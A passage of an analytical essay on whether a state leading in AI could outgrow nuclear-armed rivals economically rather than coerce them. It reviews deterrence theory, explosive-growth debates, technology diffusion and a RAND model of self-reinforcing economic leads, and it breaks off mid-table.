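# Outgrowing nuclear rivals instead of coercing them after an AI lead

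## Why an AI leader might grow past its nuclear rivals instead of threatening them

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and for most of the past eighty years those weapons have limited what a stronger country can do to a weaker one. A country cannot safely conquer a state that could destroy several of its cities in return, or force that state to give up territory or change its government. Suppose one state or bloc, the AI leader, has the most capable AI and the means to use it across its whole economy, while a nuclear-armed rival falls behind. Even if the gap between them became enormous, the rival's missiles would still work, so it is unclear how much the lead would help against that rival.

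The leader might use AI to disable the rival's nuclear forces and then dictate terms. Or it might leave the rival alone and outgrow it, expanding its own factories, energy supply and perhaps holdings in space until the rival produced only a tiny share of the world's output, even though it kept all its warheads and territory. Outgrowing looks far safer than a nuclear confrontation, but only if the rival is willing to let it happen, and at some point the rival might prefer to risk nuclear war.

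### How a weaker state deters a stronger one

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making the act look too dangerous, or too uncertain, to be worth trying. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, explained that nuclear deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines for this. Even if an enemy destroyed London and every naval base, a submarine commander at sea could still open a letter from the prime minister that may contain orders to fire back. Some submarines can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would gain very little by destroying all but one of them.

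An attacker could try to prevent nuclear retaliation in three ways: destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with each of these but doubt that it will help enough. Many of the countermeasures are cheap. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, and they can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or simply drive faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker has to find everything at the same moment and can never rehearse the operation against the real target. A rival could therefore fall far behind the AI leader in technology and still keep its deterrent.

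Analysts disagree about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Academics usually hold that a first strike which destroys 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", on the reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An AI leader that favoured damage limitation would see more value in partial defences, and its rival would have more reason to fear them.

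Nuclear threats are also hard to believe in disputes that fall short of national survival, because carrying one out would usually be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling answered this problem with what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can make war somewhat more likely through accident, panic or loss of control, without threatening to start one on purpose, and let the other side decide whether the prize is worth the shared danger. Deliberately raising the danger to make the other side give way is called brinkmanship. President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 was an example. American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make Soviet submarines surface, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A frightened captain might have started a war that neither government had decided on.

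Wealth counts for less in contests between nuclear states than one would expect. Winter-Levy describes these contests as a "balance of nerves" in which the side that cares more about the outcome will run the greater risk, and the other side knows it. He puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always take steps that add to the risk of escalation. There is therefore a limit to what pressure can achieve against a nuclear state, and demands that affect its territory or the survival of its regime exceed that limit. Outgrowing a rival appears to stay within it, since the AI leader demands nothing.

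### A route to dominance without force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in 2014 as "technological and other advantages sufficient" for an actor "to achieve complete world domination". The nearest historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Its small early stockpile probably would not have been enough for world domination, and the American government did not try. Winter-Levy says it held back partly because its leaders believed the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and because they did not want to be the aggressor in a new war. He also finds Bostrom's concept underspecified, because technological superiority is not the same as political control. The United States, for example, lost to the Taliban despite having far superior technology.

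Most discussion of a decisive strategic advantage assumes that it would be military. Tom Davidson proposed an economic route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that a country could gain the same advantage by coming to dominate world output, without aggression and without breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use military force to stop the leader, which is the most important question when a rival has nuclear weapons.

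### The premises of the argument

With the military question put back in, the argument for outgrowing a nuclear rival has five premises.

1. AI makes economic growth much faster. At familiar speeds outgrowing barely happens. If two economies start level and one grows at 5 per cent a year while the other grows at 2 per cent, the faster one needs about 160 years to become 99 times as large. At 30 per cent against 3 per cent it needs about 20. Davidson's scenario, in which one country ends up with more than 99 per cent of world output, relies on growth that keeps accelerating. Whether land, energy and materials would permit such growth, on Earth or in space, is the test of this premise.

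2. The AI leader keeps most of the gain. Technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others by trade, copying, spying or theft, works against it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the conditions under which an economic lead becomes permanent all the same, and American controls on the sale of AI chips to China are a real attempt to slow diffusion down.

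3. Growth breaks no rule and attacks no one. Building power stations at home plainly qualifies. Taking most of the solar system's energy before anyone else can reach it is a harder case, as is cutting a rival off from technology it used to buy.

4. Rivals do not intervene. States have gone to war, or thought seriously about it, because they expected to be weaker later. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growth, and American officials in the early 1960s discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The Soviet Union is the great counterexample, a nuclear power that fell behind economically and did not start a war over it. Present nuclear doctrines matter here too, and so do proposals to threaten a leading AI project with sabotage.

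5. A large enough gap makes the rivals negligible. North Korea and Pakistan, both far poorer than their main adversaries, are the obvious cases to examine, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that wealth does not defeat deterrence. Missile defence is the likeliest way in which it might.

These premises are in tension. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country, or a bloc of allies, could outgrow the rest only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. Private companies would want to sell AI services and machines abroad, and the government would have to stop many of those sales, at some cost to its own economy. A rival would see this as a deliberate campaign to hold it back. So the more the leader does to keep its gains from spreading, the less convincingly it can claim to be merely growing, and the more reason the rival has to intervene.

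Winter-Levy points out that an intelligence agency could use AI to get much better at finding missiles without the other side noticing, whereas a vast building programme changes the physical landscape, so other states can see it and respond. An industrial expansion large enough to outgrow a nuclear power would be among the most visible things a country can do. That visibility gives the rival time to hide its launchers and add to its arsenal, which makes a surprise attack on it less tempting. It also gives the rival years to compare its present strength with its likely future strength.

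The AI leader would presumably try to reassure its rival during those years. Davidson suggests that a leading country might credibly commit to respect the sovereignty of others while it takes resources in space. Such a promise faces a commitment problem because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. The rival would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever governs the leading country decades later, when that country might lose very little by breaking the promise.

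### What "negligible" means

Much of the appeal of outgrowing a rival comes from the word "negligible", which can mean three different things: that the rival produces a tiny share of world output, that it has no influence over the future, or that it cannot harm the leader.

Outgrowing a rival leaves it, by definition, with a tiny share of output, but its people could still live comfortably. Its economy could keep expanding and its citizens could get richer every year while its share fell towards zero. The decline need not affect its borders or its government. Governments also care about rank and security, though only their behaviour can show how much. If they cared only about the absolute welfare of their people, they would have little reason to risk anything to prevent the decline.

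Influence over the future means deciding what happens to resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that stayed within its own borders would have almost none of the resources that an economy spread across the solar system could use. Davidson argues that a country could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming those resources while it was ahead. Outgrowing a rival in this way might deprive it of influence over the future, but only if the rival declined to bargain with its nuclear weapons. A rival's influence need not be proportional to its output. If it can still destroy the leader's cities, it can demand a share of space, or a veto over some project it finds frightening, and back the demand with brinkmanship. The leader would then have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept to keep everything for itself.

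Outgrowing a rival does not remove its ability to do harm, because a rich city is no harder to destroy than a poor one. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, and they still struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. North Korea's share of economic output is already negligible, but it remains a serious threat to Seoul, which is within range of its weapons.

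Wealth could in principle pay for safety too. An AI leader with a hundred times its rival's resources could build far more interceptors, bury or disperse its industry, and move part of its economy off the planet. Growth alone would not bring this about, so the leader would have to choose to take these steps. A rival that could tolerate a shrinking share of output might not tolerate losing its nuclear threat, its only remaining leverage over the leader, and it would have to act before the defences were finished. If outgrowing a rival does lead to a nuclear crisis, the crisis seems more likely to come while these defences are being built than when the rival's share of world output falls below some particular percentage.

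### AI and economic growth in late 2026

The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development differs between laboratories. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for 11 weeks. It found that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. From these figures the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, inferred that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now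 expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research at Google DeepMind had not accelerated significantly from end to end, although AI had automated some components of it. By late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). There is no comparable acceleration in national economies. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world growth at 3.1 per cent this year, down from 3.5 per cent in 2025, and American growth at 2.3 per cent both this year and next, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for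 world growth this year*. The AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas, but the United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is growing more slowly than the world as a whole.

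## A growth scenario in which one country produces almost all of the world's output

The scenario in Tom Davidson's Forethought essay depends on economic growth becoming much faster. Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so the size of its workforce limits its growth. Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), combined with robots that can do physical labour, to remove that limit. A country could then spend output on data centres and robots to do work that now needs people, and spend part of the extra output they produce on building more of them.

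If nothing else changed, the economy would grow at a fast but steady rate. But growth would accelerate, because a bigger economy can also do more research, which raises the output of each chip and robot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the part of this loop that runs through AI. Higher output finances more computing power for experiments, training and everyday use, which makes the AI more capable and raises output again. The result is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

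### Why a lead widens when growth accelerates

Ordinary exponential growth leaves shares of output alone. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, and both grow at 3 per cent a year for 33 years, they reach about 159 and 106. The larger one still has 60 per cent of the total. For superexponential growth Davidson uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the time since the start and k is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

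In this example, the same two economies start at 60 and 40, and they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If k is set so that the larger one starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, the smaller one starts at 2 per cent. The larger economy first doubles after about 17 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 33 years. At that point the denominator in the formula for output reaches zero and output becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

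| Share of the time to blow-up | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Time the larger economy needs to double again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 17 years |
| One half | 120 | 60 | 67% | 8 years |
| Nine tenths | 600 | 100 | 86% | 20 months |
| 99 hundredths | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 2 months |

The smaller economy's output almost triples in 33 years, which is strong growth by any ordinary standard, but its share of total output falls from 40 per cent to 2 per cent.

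No real economy could follow the equation to the end, because land, energy and materials are finite and growth must slow at some point. Growth also faces an obstacle well before those limits, because every feedback loop takes time to complete, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He writes about AI systems that build better AI systems, but a robot factory also needs weeks or months to build another. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so total output stays finite. Ord concludes that growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and that this should be expected by default.

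A country can still outgrow another without the blow-up. When two countries follow the same accelerating path, the smaller one stays the same number of years behind, and the ratio of their outputs depends on how many times the leader's output doubles in those years. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger, as in the table, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large, and produces more than 99 per cent of the two countries' output. If growth stopped accelerating when doublings took five years, the same 14-year lead would give it about 87 per cent, and with ten-year doublings about 73 per cent. The rival therefore becomes negligible only if growth gets extremely fast by historical standards. Davidson thinks that both AI labour and physical infrastructure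 could eventually double in weeks.

### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. The dispute is largely about bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done, and they call the slowest tasks weak links. If an economy needs ten equally important tasks that are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), and machines do five of them in unlimited amounts, total output only doubles. If machines do nine, output rises tenfold, and it becomes unlimited only when they can also do the tenth.

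Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the idea that automating new tasks matters more than improving the machines already in use. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They project that if AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth will speed up but reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060.

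The first of those projections would more or less rule out outgrowing a nuclear rival. Suppose the AI leader started with 60 per cent of the two countries' combined output and grew at 2.5 per cent a year for fifty years, while its rival grew at 1.5 per cent. The leader's share would rise to about 71 per cent, and the rival would still be a large economy.

Economists have also made the case for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theory and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson wrote with three economists, also considers the automation of research. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which normally holds growth back. But progress in one field of technology helps research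 in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere makes growth blow up within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result if tasks are automated fast enough.

The two camps disagree about that last condition. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of their disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Both Jones and Davidson expect explosive growth once machines can do everything. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the gains come late because machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace of automation from the past, and they got their record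 of which tasks were automated when by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. If AI learned new tasks much faster than any earlier machine, their dates would be too late. Davidson's argument, however, requires robots to replace almost all manual work, which fast progress in software does not guarantee.

Most forecasters expect modest growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its coauthors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group, including the employees of AI companies, expected the American economy to grow 2.5 per cent a year, compared with official and private baselines of 1.7 to 2 per cent. The survey closed well before METR measured how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic,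 so some respondents may have changed their minds. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists forecasts that assume AI replaces only part of human labour, and these put the total gain in output, mostly over about ten years, anywhere from roughly 1 per cent to 45 per cent. It also cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth reaches 45 per cent every year if AI can do all human tasks. The White House economists treat that case as outside their analysis, but it is the only one in which a nuclear power could become economically negligible within a few decades.

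### Trade, and why the leader needs more than half of world output

The two economies in the table do not trade with each other, and Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that real countries do. When countries trade freely, they share the benefits of one another's size, and the growth rate depends on the output of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading with the other 75 per cent and they traded together, the equation implies that they would grow faster. By the time they were nine tenths of the way to their blow-up, the American share would have fallen to less than 5 per cent. Davidson does not think the United States could avoid this by bargaining with the other countries one at a time, because they could do better without it than it could without them.

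Davidson replies that the leader, or a bloc built around it, needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. He also thinks the United States could reach that share alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 per cent to 8, between 1500 and 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio grew eightfold, the United States would produce about 72 per cent of the total. For China, which has about 20 per cent today, the same calculation gives two thirds.

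The British comparison is weak support for this. The period starts more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and Britain still produced only a twelfth of world output at its end. Multiplying a very small share by eight is much easier than multiplying a share that is already a quarter of the world economy, because a leader that large has to outgrow nearly everyone else at once. The allied bloc is the more realistic candidate. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, may be an early form of one. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), its members range from Japan, which makes equipment for chip factories, to Qatar, which invests in data centres.

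Even a bloc with more than half of world output could not make everything it needs. Chips are the standard example, because the most advanced chip factories need machines built by the Dutch company ASML. A country cut off from ASML would have to rediscover years of accumulated knowledge. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade could cut everyone's output to a third for a while. He argues that the leader might accept this loss anyway, or threaten to end trade in order to negotiate a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. If the economy were doubling every year or every week, the losses would not last long.

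How long the losses last depends heavily on when trade stops. In the example with 60 and 40, an economy that lost two thirds of its output at the start would take about 67 years to recover. If the loss came 90% of the way to the blow-up, recovery would take about seven years, and at 99% it would take about eight months. The AI leader therefore has good reason to keep trading until growth is very fast, and until then its trading partners can keep learning from its products.

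### Whether rivals could copy the leader's technology

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent technologies that everyone else can then copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to work through a problem, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay for access to an AI model can train their own models on its answers. Anyone who gets hold of a chip, phone or robot can take it apart.

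He also expects most factories built after AGI to be outside the United States, even if the United States has a large lead in AI. The leader would have a huge supply of AI labour, but that labour is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI system might show workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German manufacturer might keep most of the profit. In the discussion after the essay, Davidson added that the output would count towards German GDP and that the German government could tax it.

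An American government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid such deals. Each one makes both companies richer, but the buyer's country also learns how to make the technology, and the seller has no reason to care about that. In principle the government could allow a sale if foreigners paid enough to compensate for the knowledge they gained, but Davidson thinks this would take an implausible amount of coordination. A ban, though, might send the American companies' customers to Chinese competitors.

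Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, disputed this part of Forethought's essay in a long exchange with Davidson on the online forum LessWrong. He had argued for a similar view six years earlier in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019). He thinks a large enough AI lead makes copying too slow to matter. Suppose AI has made the leader's technical progress a hundred times faster. Engineers elsewhere would still need months to buy a new product, take it apart and build something like it. In six months the leader would have made as much progress as it once made in fifty years, so the copy would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know anything worth stealing.

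Davidson answered that copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because whoever copies starts with more clues. The two men then realised that Kokotajlo was picturing followers with human engineers, or engineers with much weaker AI, while Davidson assumed that the followers had AI almost as good as the leader's. Davidson conceded that at the height of a rapid improvement in AI software, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expects that improvement to run out. Followers would then soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and they could catch up if building robots and factories still took years. Kokotajlo expects the software improvement and the building to overlap, so that the leader would have more than half of the world's useful output before anyone else had comparable AI. He thinks that China,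 or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world from a six-month lead if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

Which of them is right depends on how long followers take to copy the leader compared with how long the economy takes to double. If followers are six months behind, the leader's economy is about 1.4 times as large as an otherwise identical follower's when output doubles every year, and 64 times as large when it doubles every month. The White House chapter cites a Microsoft estimate that in 2025 only 11 months separated the best American AI model from the best Israeli one, with five other countries in between. Davidson guesses that robots and factories would take about a year to double soon after AGI. On those figures, diffusion would at first keep followers from falling far behind, and Kokotajlo would be right only if growth then became many times faster before they caught up.

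Kokotajlo himself wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the main arguments of his 2019 essay was "importantly flawed", although he still saw a reasonable chance of a decisive strategic advantage. The review also raises a problem similar to Davidson's. A company that keeps its inventions to itself preserves its lead but gives up sales, and competitors that sell theirs might overtake it.

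In Davidson's version, a nuclear-armed rival would have years to copy the leader's technology and strengthen its own forces. In Kokotajlo's, it might have only a few months between realising that it was about to become negligible and losing the means to prevent it, and governments make mistakes under that kind of time pressure.

### The risk that the winning bloc would split

The last objection in the essay is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading only with one another. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first group.

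Davidson suggests several reasons why they might join anyway. People take part in coups even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. The members of a bloc might use AI to commit to never splitting, or they might share an ideology, such as democracy, that a smaller group could not use to justify breaking away. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of its economy from leaving. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing, but they apply to different winners. The United States government could prevent a split, but the country produces only a quarter of world output. The United States and its allies together produce more than half, but they have no common government, so they would have to rely on a shared ideology and believe that it would last as long as the growth did.

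### What keeping the lead would require

Davidson's answers to objections add several conditions to the route he presents as peaceful. Besides banning sales abroad, the AI leader would have to exclude the rival from its trading bloc and persuade its allies to do the same, even if they had profitable business with the rival. It would also have to guard its technology closely enough to stop spies and hackers. In the version of the scenario Davidson thinks most likely, the United States and its allies extend the existing controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries.

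None of these acts is an armed attack, and governments often refuse to sell things to one another. But a rival that could no longer buy chips, robots or AI services at any price would blame the country refusing to sell them and could do little about it economically, whereas a rival that had only been slow to adopt AI could blame itself and try to do better.

The fastest scenarios involve more than export bans. Davidson objected that companies like ASML could refuse to cooperate with an AI leader and wait six months for the leader's competitor to offer better terms. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML for its data, attempt a hostile takeover, hire away its staff with bribes or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might be able to stop anyone else from developing comparable AI for years, for example by sabotage. A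 leader that sabotaged a nuclear power's AI projects would be doing more than growing its own economy.

The White House chapter describes a current American plan to achieve dominance in AI through technology exports, but the more AI the United States sells, the harder it becomes to keep the benefits at home. Davidson thinks many Americans would also object to shutting democratic countries out of trade and making everyone poorer, including themselves. He considers one exception, in which a small group seizes power in the United States, uses obedient AI to run the government and economy, and blocks whatever trade it likes. Such a group would be better able than an elected government to outgrow the world, but a rival would have much less reason to trust it.

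Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to use it to build factories and robots before competitors caught up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson gave a more realistic starting point of about $250 billion and a six-month lead. Monthly doubling would then yield only $16 trillion, so the doublings would have to speed up considerably along the way, and he would still bet against it. A company could refuse trades that help its competitors more easily than a country could, but its own government would have strong reasons to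 step in before it became an industrial power in its own right.

The essay does not consider military force. Winter-Levy raised nuclear deterrence with Davidson in an exchange that Davidson posted in the comments. Winter-Levy argued that before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist pressure depended on the size of its economy, because a large economy could pay for a large army. Nuclear weapons ended that dependence, in Winter-Levy's view, and even explosive economic growth would not restore it. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this and gave two answers. First, the leader would still control the long-run future if it held nearly all the resources of space. This is less than Bostrom's complete world domination, since a rival on Earth could still refuse the leader's demands. Second, a lead that large would probably bring technology that could, at some point, take away the rival's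 ability to retaliate. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to prevent it.

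## RAND's model of when an economic lead becomes permanent

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether followers could copy an AI leader's technology before the leader grew out of reach. Tobias Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) presents a mathematical model that can produce either result. Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, to work out when a head start in AGI fades and when it reinforces itself.

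He calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage. Once a leader has one, the gap keeps widening on its own, and short of a large outside shock, the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter. Being far ahead, as the United States is of Russia, is not enough, because the gap must feed its own growth. A leader could also have this advantage while barely ahead. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term does not imply that the leader could coerce anyone.

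### How the gaps feed one another

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they have deployed AI across the economy (z), and how much hardware they have for running it (h), such as chips and data centres. Where investment responds slowly, he adds a gap in ordinary capital. Together these determine the gap in income per person. He writes each gap with a Δ and measures it as a logarithm, so zero means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

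Better AI is cheaper to run and more reliable, so businesses use more of it. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, and the leader can spend part of that income on hardware, which lets it run more AI. Meanwhile the follower imitates and invests, which tends to close each gap. As long as hardware is plentiful, and once the initial head start has worn off, two equations describe the contest:

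yearly change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

Here β is how strongly deployment improves technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment. λx and λz are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps change on their own. A negative rate shrinks the gap. At −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. The model represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λx, meaning that the technology gap widens by itself because the leader's AI helps it build better AI and the follower cannot get the same help.

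### Two ways to pull away without an intelligence explosion

Suppose that λx is negative, so technology does spread to the follower. The technology gap can still grow if βΔz adds more to it than imitation takes away, and the deployment gap can grow if ρΔx does the same. Both can grow together only if

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. In his parameter table, β and ρ range from 0 to 1, λx is never below −0.30, and λz is between −0.36 and −0.09. If λx is negative, the right-hand side is therefore at most 0.108, and setting both β and ρ to one third would exceed it. The ranges for β and ρ are guesses, because no economy has yet run on AGI.

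The flywheel stalls when the leader runs out of hardware. From then on it can deploy more AI only by building more data centres, so what matters is how much of its extra income it reinvests. The condition for pulling away becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ is the strength with which the income gap increases the hardware gap, and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes on its own. Reinvestment helps the leader twice. It raises the left-hand side and, because λh is negative, it also brings the sum in brackets closer to zero. This is the hardware-reinvestment moat, in which the follower's lower income prevents it from buying the hardware it would need to catch up.

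Three of the report's illustrative cases show how the two conditions work:

| Case | βρ | λxλz | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.0005 | 0.060 | The gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.015 | The gap lasts but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | 0.810 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.020 | The gap runs away |

In the scaling wall case, β is only 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, while λx and λz are both −0.25. Neither condition holds, and the two economies soon return to parity. In the flywheel case, λx and λz are −0.2, so technology still spreads quickly, but β and ρ are both 0.9. With plentiful hardware, the lead, measured as a ratio, would eventually square every year, so 3 to 1 would become 9 to 1 and then 81 to 1. With the same values but scarce hardware, it would square about every four and a half years.

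The stable gap meets the first condition but narrowly fails the second. The leader starts to pull away, then runs short of hardware and cannot add it fast enough. Its μ of 0.05 corresponds roughly to putting 5 per cent of GDP into AI infrastructure. In late 2025 the world was spending about 0.4 per cent of its output on cloud infrastructure. At 6.5 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the gap would become self-reinforcing. Just past that threshold it would widen so slowly that an observer might need many years to notice the difference.

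### Results from 4,000 simulated contests

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges 4,000 times and ran each contest for 20 years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. He labelled a run "DEA-100" if the gap was self-reinforcing and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. If such a leader put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend in one year what the follower earned in ten. It would also produce 99 per cent of the two economies' output if their populations were equal, about the share in Davidson's scenario, or 96 per cent if the follower had four times as many people.

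About half of the runs (2,024) reached the hundredfold gap. The share was 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow capital, and 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast capital. Roughly a fifth of the runs converged, regardless of the length of the head start. In the remaining runs, the gap was self-reinforcing but grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A rival might therefore hardly notice that the leader had a decisive economic advantage.

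Of the 2,024 runs, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. The hardware-reinvestment moat accounted for another 80, and the development flywheel alone accounted for two. The flywheel is rare because the leader nearly always runs short of hardware, though about two thirds of random draws for β and ρ would satisfy the inequality even at the fastest rates of catching up. In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took only three years.

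The headline figure of one half depends heavily on the range for λx, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Because Sytsma drew values evenly across this range, about five eighths of the contests had an intelligence explosion from the start. About 78 per cent of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 5 or 6 per cent of the others. He derived the upper limit from estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and that automated research might quadruple the pace. He also assumed that half of this progress counts towards the technology gap and that the leader stops a quarter of the speed-up from spreading. If the leader stopped only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1. The simulations therefore cannot establish how likely a decisive economic advantage is. They are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on whether followers can get the same help from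 AI in their own research.

Several simplifications also affect the results. The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, which removes the weak links that Jones and Tonetti expect to slow growth. An appendix relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible, but while people still do much of the work, extra AI may add less to output. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services between the two economies, as well as third countries and alliances, so the follower cannot gain from joining a larger bloc. Finally, it fixes the rates at which followers catch up. If they imitated faster as they fell further behind, a gap that grows without limit in the model could instead level off at a very large size.

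### When intervention works

Sytsma next took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower intervene when the leader's income was five times its own. He tested two packages of measures. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and supply chains, which slows its research and its building of hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table gives the share of runs in which the follower avoided the hundredfold gap.

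| Measure | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
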